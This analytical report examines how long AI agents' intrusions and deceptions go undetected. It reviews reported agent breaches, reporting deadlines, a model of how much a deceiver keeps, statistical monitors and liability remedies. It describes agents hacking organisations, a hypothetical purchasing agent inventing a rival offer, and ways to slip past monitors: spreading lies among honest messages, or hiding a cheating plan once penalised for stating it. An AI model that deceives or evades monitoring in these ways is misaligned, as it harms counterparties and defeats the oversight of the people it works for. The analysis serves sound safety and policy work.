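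The agent broke in on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs, so detection took at most 54 days. OpenAI waited at least another 29 days before emailing Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 days because it counts from 18 June, the date in UTC. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the wait after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts".

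The email also sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox Services Australia had set up for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and were used to receiving hoaxes there. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. The public heard about it later in September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a review.

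OpenAI's reporting policy may add to delays of this kind. On 16 September, the company published a framework for disclosing misconduct by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare case. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", though OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Publishing details of a weakness before its owner has fixed it could help attackers, but this reason for delay doesn't apply to most lies. The supplier would gain nothing from learning late that no rival offer existed.

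Anthropic also disclosed some incidents months after they happened. On 30 July 2026, it announced that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some of which dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic revealed a fourth case in September.

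### Comparing the dates

The table lists three of these intrusions alongside two cases from earlier sections: the blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh and the XZ Utils backdoor. Only the XZ Utils case is clearly deception for gain, and a person carried it out.

| | RubyGems | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Shambaugh post | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of case** | Intrusion by AI agents | Intrusion by an AI agent | Intrusion by AI agents | Possible deception by an AI agent | Deception by a person |
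| **Act** | 5–12 May 2026 | 19 June 2026 | 11–13 July 2026 | 11 February 2026 | 23–24 February 2024 |
| **First warning** | None reported | None reported | About 26 May | None reported | April–June 2022, in hindsight |
| **Discovery** | By 12 May, by RubyGems | By 12 August, by OpenAI | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | By 12 February, by Shambaugh | By 28 March, by an outside developer |
| **Attribution** | 11 September | By 12 August | 20 July | Mid-February, to an anonymous operator | By 28 March, to an account name |
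| **Notice to those affected** | By 11 September, from outside researchers | 10 September | 20 July | He found it himself | 28 March |
| **Public disclosure** | 12 May; source on 11 September | Late September | 16 July; source on 21 July | 12 February | 29 March |

In three of the five cases, the victim found the problem within about a week. A flood of malicious packages is easy to notice, and Shambaugh could read the attack on himself. The Medicare agent left no obvious sign, and Services Australia learned of it only from OpenAI. The purchasing agent's lie also leaves no obvious sign, because the supplier sees a normal email and contract.

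### How long people get away with fraud and intrusion

Frauds by employees typically last much longer than these incidents. *Occupational Fraud 2024*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, reports a median of 12 months between the start of a fraud and its detection. Human intruders in computer networks are usually found sooner. *M-Trends 2025*, from Google's security firm Mandiant, reports a median of 11 days for intrusions that the firm investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when the victim found the intruder and 26 days when an outside organisation alerted the victim.

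These figures measure how long the victim's side took to find out. RubyGems and Hugging Face were quick by that standard, while Services Australia was much slower than the typical victim of a human intruder. The company behind the agents took nine days to recognise its own part in the Hugging Face case, up to 54 days in the Medicare case and about four months in the RubyGems case.

Neither human figure predicts how long an AI agent's deception would last. The fraud figure is the closer comparison, since a fraud victim trusts the deceiver and has no reason to look. But an employee can keep a scheme off the books, whereas an AI agent often leaves detailed logs that another program can search, though this shortens the delay only if someone runs the search.

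### Cases that nobody has found

These figures all leave out undiscovered cases, which have no recorded delay, so the figures make detection look faster than it is.

Suppose ten AI agents each deceive someone on the same day. A year later, people have discovered six of the lies, after 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 90 days. The median of those six is 15 days, halfway between 10 and 20. The other four lies have already lasted more than 365 days, so they belong at the end of the list:

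2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 90, over 365, over 365, over 365, over 365

The median of all ten cases is 65 days, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, 40 and 90. This is more than four times the median of the discovered cases alone.

Let f be the share of all cases that people have found. If every undiscovered case has already lasted longer than any discovered one, the median delay is the time by which a fraction 0.5/f of the discovered cases had been found. In the example, 0.5/0.6 is about 0.83, so the true median falls around the point where five of the six discovered lies had come to light. If f is below one half, the fraction is greater than 1, and the median is longer than every recorded delay. With 20 lies and the same six discoveries, researchers could conclude only that the median exceeds a year.

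Medical researchers have standard methods for studies that end while some patients are still alive, which is a similar problem. But they know how many patients they enrolled, while nobody knows how many lies remain undiscovered. A company could estimate f, the share of deceptions that are discovered, by planting known deceptions among its agents' messages and counting how many its monitors catch. If the monitors caught 12 of 20, the estimate would be 0.6, although real lies might be harder to spot than planted ones.

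At the end of August 2026, the Hugging Face breach was the only one of the three intrusions in the table that the public could link to OpenAI, and the company had taken nine days to identify its agents. By the end of September, the Medicare case had added a delay of up to 54 days, and the RubyGems case had added one of 129 days, counting from the first uploads. The median delay rose from 9 to 54 days because older cases had come to light. Willison asks how many more such incidents remain undiscovered.

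The cases people find may also be the easiest to detect. Hundreds of the RubyGems packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and one agent left a comment calling its own code malicious. An agent trying to hide a lie would be unlikely to label it. But some of the long delays partly reflect new searches through old records, and a company that runs those searches routinely should find later cases sooner.

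### Reporting deadlines that start at discovery

Several laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents, but the deadlines generally run from when the company learns of an incident, not when it happens. The last column of the table applies each deadline to the Medicare dates, assuming that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August. This is hypothetical, because the breach may not meet these laws' definitions of an incident, and New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027.

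| Law | Deadline | When it starts | Latest date in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 15 August |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | 27 August |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually 15 days at most | The provider becomes aware of the incident | 27 August |
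| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The provider learns of the incident | No fixed date |

OpenAI sent its email on 10 September, so a fixed deadline would have produced a report two to four weeks earlier. None of these laws shortens the 54 days before discovery, so even the 72-hour limit would have left up to 57 days between the break-in and the report. A company that never searches its logs may never find anything to report.

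The laws also leave out some models and many lies. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty for general-purpose models applies only once a model is on the market. The model that carried out most of that breach was internal. California's law covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An $80,000 lie to a supplier would almost certainly not qualify. All of these reports go to public authorities, so a company could meet every deadline and never tell the supplier.

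## Calculating how much delay can be tolerated

How much delay is tolerable depends on how quickly the deceiver's gain becomes permanent. A victim loses little from a 54-day delay when a discount builds up over three years, but almost everything when the deceiver can spend the money within an hour. A simple model can illustrate this relationship. The model is original to this report, uses invented numbers, and has not been fitted to real cases.

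### A model of the residual gain

The model uses four quantities:

- **p** is the chance that anyone ever discovers the deception.
- **d** is the mean detection delay in the cases that people discover.
- **R** is the response delay.
- **k** measures how slowly the gain becomes permanent. The share that someone can still recover at time t is exp(−t/k), which is 37% when t equals k and 14% when t equals 2k.

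The model assumes that detection delays follow an exponential distribution. This means that a lie that will eventually come to light is as likely to do so in the next hour when it is a month old as when it is new. Averaging the recoverable share over all possible delays gives

∫₀^∞ (1/d) exp(−t/d) exp(−t/k) dt = k/(k + d)

Some lies never come to light, and more of the gain slips away during the response. The share that remains with the deceiver, on average, is therefore

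residual share = 1 − p × exp(−R/k) × k/(k + d)

The table shows the result when people discover nine lies in ten (p = 0.9) and respond at once (R = 0).

| Mean detection delay | k = 10 minutes | k = 24 hours | k = 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| 6 hours | 98% | 28% | 10% |
| 10 days | Over 99% | 92% | 19% |

A 30-minute delay is close to the best that the monitoring described in the previous section can achieve. That is fast enough if the gain takes a day to become permanent, but too slow if it takes ten minutes. The residual share never falls below 10%, because one lie in ten is never detected.

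The mean delay can also be misleading. With a mean of 10 days and a k of 24 hours, victims recover about 8% of the gain, and almost nine tenths of that comes from cases discovered within two days. If every discovery took exactly 10 days, victims would recover less than 0.01%. A company that reports only its average detection time doesn't show how many cases it discovered early, and those account for most of the recovery.

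### The longest delay that still works

Suppose a company will accept a residual share of at most e. With an immediate response, rearranging the formula gives the longest mean delay it can tolerate:

d ≤ k × (p/(1 − e) − 1)

For p = 0.9, e = 0.2 and k = 24 hours, the limit is 24 × (0.9/0.8 − 1), or 3 hours. Small changes in the chance of detection move this limit a long way:

| Chance of detection | Longest tolerable mean delay |
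|---|---|
| 100% | 6 hours |
| 95% | 4.5 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 85% | 1.5 hours |
| 80% | None |

If p is below 1 − e, faster detection alone cannot meet the target. A company whose monitors find 60% of lies, as in the earlier example of planted deceptions, would leave at least 40% of the gain in place even if every discovery were instant. To leave less than that, it would have to find a larger share of the lies.

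The longer the company takes to act after discovery, the less detection delay it can tolerate. If it takes an hour, the tolerable detection delay falls from 3 hours to about 1.9. If it takes longer than about 2.8 hours, even instant detection misses the target. An alarm at midnight may achieve little if nobody can freeze a payment until nine in the morning.

### Deadlines and slow losses

Many gains don't fade smoothly. A bank or court may allow full recovery until a deadline and none afterwards. If the deadline falls a time W after the act, the response must also finish before it, and the formula becomes

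residual share = 1 − p × (1 − exp(−(W − R)/d))

Suppose a victim can recover a payment in full for 72 hours. If the mean detection delay is also 72 hours and the response is immediate, the residual share is 43%, because more than a third of the discoveries come too late. To keep the residual share to 20%, the mean delay must be at most 33 hours, or 22 hours if the response takes a day.

Regular reviews work well for this kind of deadline. If a company checks every payment once a day and acts immediately, any lie the review catches is found within 24 hours, before the 72-hour deadline. Checking every minute would recover more money only if it also caught lies that the daily review missed.

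The supplier's $80,000 discount builds up evenly over three years, so delay matters far less. With p = 0.9, a mean detection delay of 40 days and an immediate response, the average residual share is about 13%, and most of it comes from lies that nobody discovers. This figure covers only the discount. The other buyer may leave within days, so each effect of the lie needs a separate calculation.

### Lies that add up

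Suppose a purchasing agent falsely reports damaged goods every day and gets a $500 refund each time. Each refund becomes harder to recover with a k of 10 days. After t days, the agent has obtained $500 × t, but the amount still recoverable is

$500 × k × (1 − exp(−t/k))

If the company discovers the lies on day 40, the agent has obtained $20,000 and suppliers can recover about $4,900. If it discovers them on day 80, the agent has obtained $40,000 and suppliers can recover about $5,000. However long the lies continue, suppliers cannot recover more than 10 days' worth of the agent's gains.

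An agent can therefore gain more from small lies than from large ones. Suppose each lie gains $500 and has a 1% chance of discovery, and the first discovery stops the agent. The agent will tell 100 lies on average, for a total of $50,000. A second agent, whose lies gain $20,000 each but have a 50% chance of discovery, will tell two on average, for a total of $40,000. A company that investigates only large sums may lose more to the first agent than to the second.

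But repetition also produces evidence. Forty reports of damaged deliveries in 40 days would be suspicious even if each looked plausible on its own.

### The price of a faster alarm

Statisticians call the problem of spotting a change in a stream of observations *sequential change detection*. Factories used early methods for this to check product quality. In 1954, E. S. Page introduced the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which adds up weak evidence until there is enough to raise an alarm.

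Suppose a program checks an agent's messages and flags 10% of honest messages and 26% of lies. A flag is 2.6 times as likely for a lie as for an honest message, so it adds ln(2.6), or 0.96, to a running score. An unflagged message subtracts 0.20. The score can't fall below zero, which prevents a long honest record from cancelling out later evidence. While the agent is honest, the score tends to stay near zero. Once the agent lies in every message, the score rises by about 0.1 per message on average.

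The alarm threshold determines both the delay and the number of false alarms. Let G be the average number of honest messages between false alarms, and D the average evidence that each lie provides. The expected number of lies before an alarm is then roughly

ln(G)/D

With D = 0.1 and G = 10,000, the alarm sounds after about 92 lies. Accepting a hundred times as many false alarms, one every 100 messages, would only halve this to 46. Doubling the evidence per lie would also halve it, with no extra false alarms.

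Gary Lorden formalized this trade-off in 1971. No method gives the shortest average delay for every possible starting time of a change. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, Lorden therefore fixed the average time between false alarms and looked for the method with the smallest worst-case expected delay. He showed that Page's method is close to optimal when false alarms are rare. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) consider Lorden's standard pessimistic, but they note in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that later researchers proved a slightly modified version of Page's method exactly optimal by that standard.

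A company can use the formula to decide how many false alarms to accept. Suppose each false alarm costs $50 to investigate, each lie gains $500 that nobody recovers, and the agent starts a run of lies once every 100,000 messages. The table gives the approximate cost per 100,000 messages.

| Honest messages per false alarm | Lies before the alarm | Cost of false alarms | Loss from lies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
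| 100 | 46 | $50,000 | $23,000 | $73,000 |
| 1,000 | 69 | $5,000 | $34,500 | $39,500 |
| 10,000 | 92 | $500 | $46,100 | $46,600 |

A rate of one false alarm every 1,000 messages is the cheapest choice here. If each lie gained $5,000, the cheapest rate would be one every 100 messages. The company should therefore accept more false alarms when each lie gains more.

The dollar cost of an investigation may understate the burden on reviewers. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. A tired reviewer may dismiss a real alarm, which lowers p and adds to the delay.

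The estimate of 92 lies also assumes that the agent lies in every message once it starts. If it lied in one in ten messages, the difference between its flag rate and an honest agent's would shrink from 16 percentage points to 1.6. The same formula then gives about 6,800 messages, including roughly 680 lies, so an agent can hide far more lies by mixing them with honest work.

The method also needs a record of honest behaviour to compare against. If the agent lied from its first day, there is no change to detect, and a monitor trained on its early messages would classify the lies as normal. Records from a different agent may not help. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a monitor on one model's healthy runs and applied it to another model doing matching tasks. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of the second model's healthy runs and separated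 healthy runs from the rest little better than chance (AUROC 0.53). Retraining it on the second model's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.89.

### How monitors perform against the formula

Real detectors can be much slower than the formula suggests. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the formula to hallucinations, which are errors rather than deception. The detectors read an AI model's answers one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time to flag the start of a false passage. The signals contained an estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens on average, the theoretical minimum delay was ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

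The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to flag the false passages they caught. But at that false-alarm rate, every detector missed more than two thirds of the false passages, and a measure of delay that accounts for misses came to 56–66 tokens. A vendor that advertised only the 11–13 tokens would be reporting d but omitting p. Itkin estimates that the learned detector used less than a quarter of the evidence in the signals.

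Better evidence can help more than a better alarm rule. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitored a small model as it solved mathematics problems. At a tolerated false-alarm rate of about 30%, the monitors caught more than 90% of wrong solutions when they used a separate checking model, but only about half when they used the first model's own confidence, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. The monitors were tested on mistakes rather than lies, and a model that lies deliberately might do so with complete confidence.

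### A single lie

CUSUM works by accumulating evidence, and an isolated deception provides too little. In the earlier example, one flag adds 0.96 to the score and the threshold is about 9.2, so the alarm needs at least ten flags. If the purchasing agent lies once and is honest afterwards, its score will soon drift back towards zero.

An older method, the *Shewhart chart*, judges each observation separately. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, for a given rate of false alarms, it gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs. It is therefore the natural choice for detecting a single lie, but that one message must still contain strong evidence. To allow only one false alarm in 10,000 honest messages, the company would have to find a warning sign that honest messages almost never contain.

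Dubey's tests on AI agents show how much accumulating evidence depends on time. The tests covered failures such as looping or drifting from the goal, not deception. In a set of runs from another research project, the accumulating monitor caught 51% of failures that had at least nine steps left to run, while a simpler one that judged each step separately caught 17%. Neither caught any failure that ended within three steps, and 61% of the failures were that short.

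False statements were especially hard to catch. In another outside collection, Dubey's monitor detected 51% of runs in which an agent used excessive privileges, but only 4% of runs in which it gave inaccurate information. The monitor mainly tracked the agent's behavior, and an agent can write a false sentence without behaving unusually.

Comparing a claim with its source worked much better. Dubey used a program that took the data returned by an agent's tools and recalculated the totals the agent had reported. It caught all 26 fabrications that the tests had provoked. A similar check could search the purchasing agent's inbox for the rival offer before the message goes to the supplier. If no such offer exists, that one message would be enough evidence to stop the lie. The check would fail if the agent could claim that the offer came by telephone or write a fake email into its own records.

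Logging only a sample of an agent's messages is a poor defence here. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how network security teams cut costs by logging only some traffic, such as one packet in every 1,000. That can reveal an attack involving millions of packets, but at the same rate, a single lie by an agent would have a 0.1% chance of even being logged.

### Christiano's low-stakes condition

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when correcting an AI system after the fact would be enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Only its average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In that situation, if the system starts to behave badly, its developers can retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

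His formal version limits the damage from each decision. Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision could make to the final outcome if the system behaved well from then on. Let L be the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take account of a mistake. (Christiano writes k for latency, but k already has another meaning here.) Over T decisions, the goal is to lose no more, compared with a well-behaved system, than an amount proportional to

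ρ × L × √T

Suppose each decision could cost at most $500 and retraining lags by 100 decisions, so ρL is $50,000. If we ignore the constant of proportionality, the limit on total loss over a million decisions is $50 million, or $50 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the limit rises to $500 million, but the average falls to $5 per decision as the system learns.

Christiano uses the condition to isolate a research problem and doesn't claim that real deployments meet it. He also assumes in the mathematics that developers can measure exactly how much each decision helped or harmed, though he accepts that they can't. The guarantee is proven only for a simpler class of models than modern neural networks, but he expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

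The condition can still hold when gains add up. If an agent tells 92 lies worth $500 each and the company then retrains it, the loss is $46,000, which a large company could treat as an ordinary cost. Retraining doesn't return the money to the suppliers, but the condition requires only that the loss be small for whoever is judging the stakes. A small supplier that lost the whole $46,000 might consider the stakes high.

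The condition fails if the lies prevent the correction. If the company records each invented quote as a successful negotiation, retraining will reward the agent for inventing more. Christiano recognises this danger, writing that even in a world where nothing large can change quickly, the situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

It also fails if small gains raise the stakes of later decisions. Suppose an agent with a $1,000 spending limit uses small lies to look like a good negotiator, and the company gradually raises its limit to $100,000. A single purchase can now cost up to 100 times as much as before, so the company's original value of ρ is wrong. The company has to recalculate ρ every time it gives the agent more authority, even though it is least suspicious of the agent at those times.

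Christiano describes an extreme version on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021). People might delegate so much work to AI systems that the systems control the means of choosing a replacement. He compares this to employees who take over the process for delegating work to anyone else, rather than just embezzling a little money. Eventually people couldn't reverse the changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose doing so. This scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why a low loss per decision is not enough on its own.

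### The value of waiting to learn

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, makes a related argument for caution when a decision is irreversible. People who preserve a wilderness can still develop it if they learn that it has little value, but if they develop it first, they can't restore it after learning that it was more valuable untouched. Preservation has an extra value, now known as *quasi-option value*, because it leaves people free to use what they learn.

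The purchasing company faces a similar choice about announcing its saving. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the saving rests on a lie. A true announcement is worth $10,000 today or $9,000 in two weeks, after an audit. A false one costs $40,000 in lasting damage to the company's reputation.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Announce today | 0.85 × $10,000 − 0.15 × $40,000 = $2,500 |
| Announce in two weeks without using the audit | 0.85 × $9,000 − 0.15 × $40,000 = $1,650 |
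| Announce in two weeks only if the audit finds no lie | 0.85 × $9,000 = $7,650 |

A company that ignored the chance to learn would compare the first two rows and announce today. The audit makes waiting worth $6,000 more, and this difference is the quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on the company being risk-averse, because the calculation uses only average outcomes.

The case for waiting depends on the harm being irreversible and on the audit being able to find the lie. If a correction could undo all the harm from a false announcement, announcing today would be worth 0.85 × $10,000, or $8,500, and waiting would be a mistake. If the audit caught only half of such lies, waiting would be worth $4,650, and if it caught none, the company would gain nothing by delaying.

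Fisher and other economists later qualified the argument. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of its conclusions change when people can choose how far to go, rather than having to choose all or nothing. A company can often do this, for example by telling only its shareholders about a provisional saving. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, found that the case for holding back applies more widely than many economists had thought, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. For example, a supplier that can't pay its staff this week may reasonably sign a contract before checking the buyer's claims.

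Waiting can have irreversible effects too. The OECD points out that a policy's costs may be as permanent as the harm it prevents, as when a company buys equipment that has only one use. A company that builds an expensive checking system for its agents can't recover the money if the agents turn out to be honest. A buyer that spends two weeks checking a genuine offer may lose the goods to another buyer.

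### Matching checks to stakes and reversibility

Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, has proposed a practical way to decide where speed matters. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, recommends automated monitoring that can stop an agent or alert a person while it is still working. Its authors include staff from OpenAI and Microsoft. The framework covers agents' failures in general, not just deception, and says that the need for such monitoring depends on three factors:

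- **Stakes:** how serious a failure could be. An agent that handles financial data or can create legal liability through what it writes has high stakes, while one that schedules meetings has low stakes.
- **Reversibility:** how easily someone can correct the action. The framework's examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages.
- **Affordances:** what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs more monitoring than one with a fixed set of steps.

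The purchasing agent's message to the supplier is high-stakes because it could make the company legally liable, and it counts as irreversible because nobody can unsend it. The framework would therefore support checking the message before it goes out. The framework would give less support for checking an agent that drafts text in a closed test environment, where someone can review the work later.

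Reversibility alone is a poor guide, since many irreversible actions, such as sending a polite delivery reminder, do little harm. Reversible actions can also be unsafe. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action someone can compensate for may still cause serious harm before the compensation arrives, so they don't treat their reversibility classes as a replacement for judging severity.

The framework's categories are also too broad for real decisions. It lists all financial transactions as irreversible, although banks can sometimes recall a payment within hours. Estimating the residual-gain model's k for each kind of payment could refine this label. If k is a few minutes, the company needs a check before payment, but a daily review that finds most of the lies may be enough if k is several days.

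*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) applies the same principle to supervision in general: the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it justifies beforehand. It also recommends planning for recovery before deploying an agent.

Partnership on AI warns that real-time monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm people or miss serious failures. Srikumar, the report's lead author, and Nguyen recommend concentrating monitoring on high-stakes uses, such as compliance checks on loan applications. They also argue that companies can't rely only on restricting what agents can do, because restrictions help only against failures that someone has predicted.

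Both the framework and the residual-gain model need good records to work. According to Partnership on AI's summary of its later report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, the software frameworks people use to build agents don't consistently produce the records that monitoring needs. Without those records, a company can't compare a claimed rival offer with its source or estimate p or d from its own cases.

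## Penalties, compensation and holding periods as answers to slow detection

When a deception is discovered too late to undo the gain, a court or regulator can still charge the deceiver more than the lie earned. It can also delay when gains become permanent, so that there is more time to detect a lie. Penalties cost honest companies little, but they come too late for some victims. A delay can protect those victims, though it also makes honest people wait.

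### Making deception unprofitable

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who compare what they stand to gain with the punishment and its probability. Suppose a lie gains G. With probability p, someone discovers it and makes the deceiver pay F. The expected profit is

G − p × F

The deceiver's expected gain is zero or less if the total payment on discovery, F, is at least G/p, where G is the gain from the lie and p is the chance of discovery. For a lie that gains $100 and has a 25% chance of discovery, F is at least $400. A deceiver that has already surrendered the $100 would owe at least $300 more. At the same chance of discovery, the purchasing company would have to pay at least $320,000 in total for its agent's $80,000 lie.

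This is the strongest case for relying on later remedies, because it doesn't require anyone to find the lie quickly or undo its effects. Interest can keep even a long delay from weakening the penalty. At 5% a year, a $400 penalty grows to about $463 after three years. Honest companies pay no penalty, and their transactions go through without delay.

The rule depends on knowing p, the chance of discovery, and few companies or regulators do. If p is 5%, a $400 penalty on a $100 gain leaves an average profit of $80 per lie, and the penalty should be $2,000. American courts may be unable to go that high. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the victim's loss equals the deceiver's gain, compensation and punitive damages together can reach about ten times the gain,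 which is enough only if people discover at least one lie in ten. This ratio doesn't apply to fines set by a legislature.

### Surrendering the profit and paying for the loss

Compensation repays what the victim lost, while *surrender of profits*, or disgorgement, takes what the wrongdoer gained. Suppose an AI agent uses a false safety certificate to win a cleaning contract, and its operator earns $100,000. The honest rival that came second would have earned $60,000. Compensating the rival would leave the operator with $40,000, while surrender would take the full $100,000. If a lie instead earned the operator a $5,000 commission and cost a customer $200,000, surrender would take only $5,000, so the customer would need compensation.

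A court can order a wrongdoer to surrender gains even when the victim has no financial loss. George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, published his memoirs in 1990 in breach of his contract with the government. Although the government had no financial loss that a court could measure, the House of Lords in *Attorney General v Blake* (2000) awarded it an amount equal to the roughly £90,000 that the publisher owed him.

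Making a deceiver return its gains isn't enough on its own to deter it if it expects to escape detection most of the time. With a 25% chance of discovery, someone who only has to return each $100 gain when caught still keeps $75 on average. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the US Supreme Court limited what the securities regulator can recover this way to the wrongdoer's net profits, so any extra deterrence has to come from a separate penalty.

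Making a company surrender its profit also works only if someone can calculate that profit. The purchasing company's $80,000 saving appears in its accounts, but its improved reputation does not, and a court can't order the company to hand over its reputation.

### What penalties change inside a company

Penalties apply to operators and developers, since nobody can fine a model. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, predicted at a hearing in September 2026 that companies facing liability would focus more on how they develop and train their models, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. They might instead buy insurance, raise prices and leave the model as it is.

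Retraining can backfire too. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing the plan down. Similarly, a company that trains its agent only against the lies it catches could end up with lies that are harder to catch. This would lower p, and the old penalty would then be too small.

A heavy penalty also gives the company a reason not to search its own logs. In 1994, the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed reducing the penalty for a company that reports itself to about what it would have paid on average by staying silent. With a $400 penalty and a 25% chance of discovery, the reduced penalty would be $100. Reporting then costs the company no more than silence, and the lie is still unprofitable.

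Some defendants can't pay the full penalty. A company with $150 in assets can lose no more than $150 to a $400 penalty, or an average of $37.50 per lie if the chance of discovery is 25%. To deter it from a lie that gains $100, people would have to catch at least two such lies in three. An operator could exploit this limit by running its agent through a company with almost no assets.

Other defendants escape because nobody can trace the lie to them. Even successful tracing can be slow, and RubyGems took four months to learn whose agents had attacked it. The value of p has to account for failures to trace. If people discover half of all lies and can prove who was responsible for half of those, p is 25%.

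Finally, some losses have no agreed monetary value. A court could calculate the value of the supplier's discount, but not the harm from an election decided by false beliefs. The deceiver's gain may be just as hard to measure. Someone who wants a particular candidate to win may accept a fine that would deter someone who only wanted money.

### Liability or rules in advance

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits after harm with rules set in advance. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and benefits of their activities, because a company that expects to pay for harm can choose its own precautions. It's also usually cheaper to run, since courts deal only with cases where harm occurred, while regulators have to supervise everyone. Rules work better when a company could do more harm than it can pay for or would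 probably escape a lawsuit. Shavell concluded that neither approach is adequate alone and that society should often use both.

The argument for liability is fairly strong when an agent lies to one supplier about a rival offer. The purchasing company can search its records for the offer, whereas a regulator would not know whether one existed. The argument is weaker if an agent overcharges 100,000 customers by $5 each. The agent gains $500,000, but few customers would sue over $5, so a rule requiring the company to verify its agent's claims could protect them better. Liability also depends on the company understanding its own risks, and an operator that rents an agent from a developer may not understand them.

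The two approaches can support each other. For instance, a rule requiring companies to keep agents' messages and sources for a year would make lawsuits easier to win, and so raise p.

Proposals in the US Congress reflect both approaches. The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Hawley introduced with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that people they harm could sue. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, presents this as an incentive for safer design. But *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, from the Senate Judiciary Committee, reports that one company supporting the bill told the committee that the bill's greatest value lay in "moving beyond punishment after the fact" by setting clear standards.

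The FRONTIER Act relies more on preventive rules. It would require audits and incident reports, and let the government suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants both liability rules and government power to halt dangerous models.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

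On 1 October 2026, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced a bill that would extend federal hacking law to the companies behind AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out its main provisions:

- **Operators** would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- **Developers** would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards.
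- **Federal and state attorneys general** could sue to block hacking offences, including attempted ones.

The bill addresses a gap in existing law. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that hacking offences generally require intent or knowledge, but a company may not know that its agent is breaking into a system. Fraud claims can fail for a similar reason. The bill wouldn't help with those claims, because it covers hacking and the purchasing agent sent an ordinary email.

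Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed the bill, still only a proposal on 18 November, among measures the next Congress might consider. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before the term ends in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump has opposed anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

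Another proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A deceived supplier is a third party because it has no contract with the developer. However, Crowell & Moring describe this bill, too, as about hacking.

### Contract terms that shift responsibility to customers

These bills would place more responsibility on developers, but some developers' contracts shift it to customers. Meta's new Commercial Terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. The terms were due to take effect on 30 October 2026, and Meta treats continued business use as acceptance. Its separate terms for business AI agents require customers to cover Meta's costs if someone sues over what an agent did. They also exclude Meta's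 liability for lost profits and punitive damages as far as the law allows.

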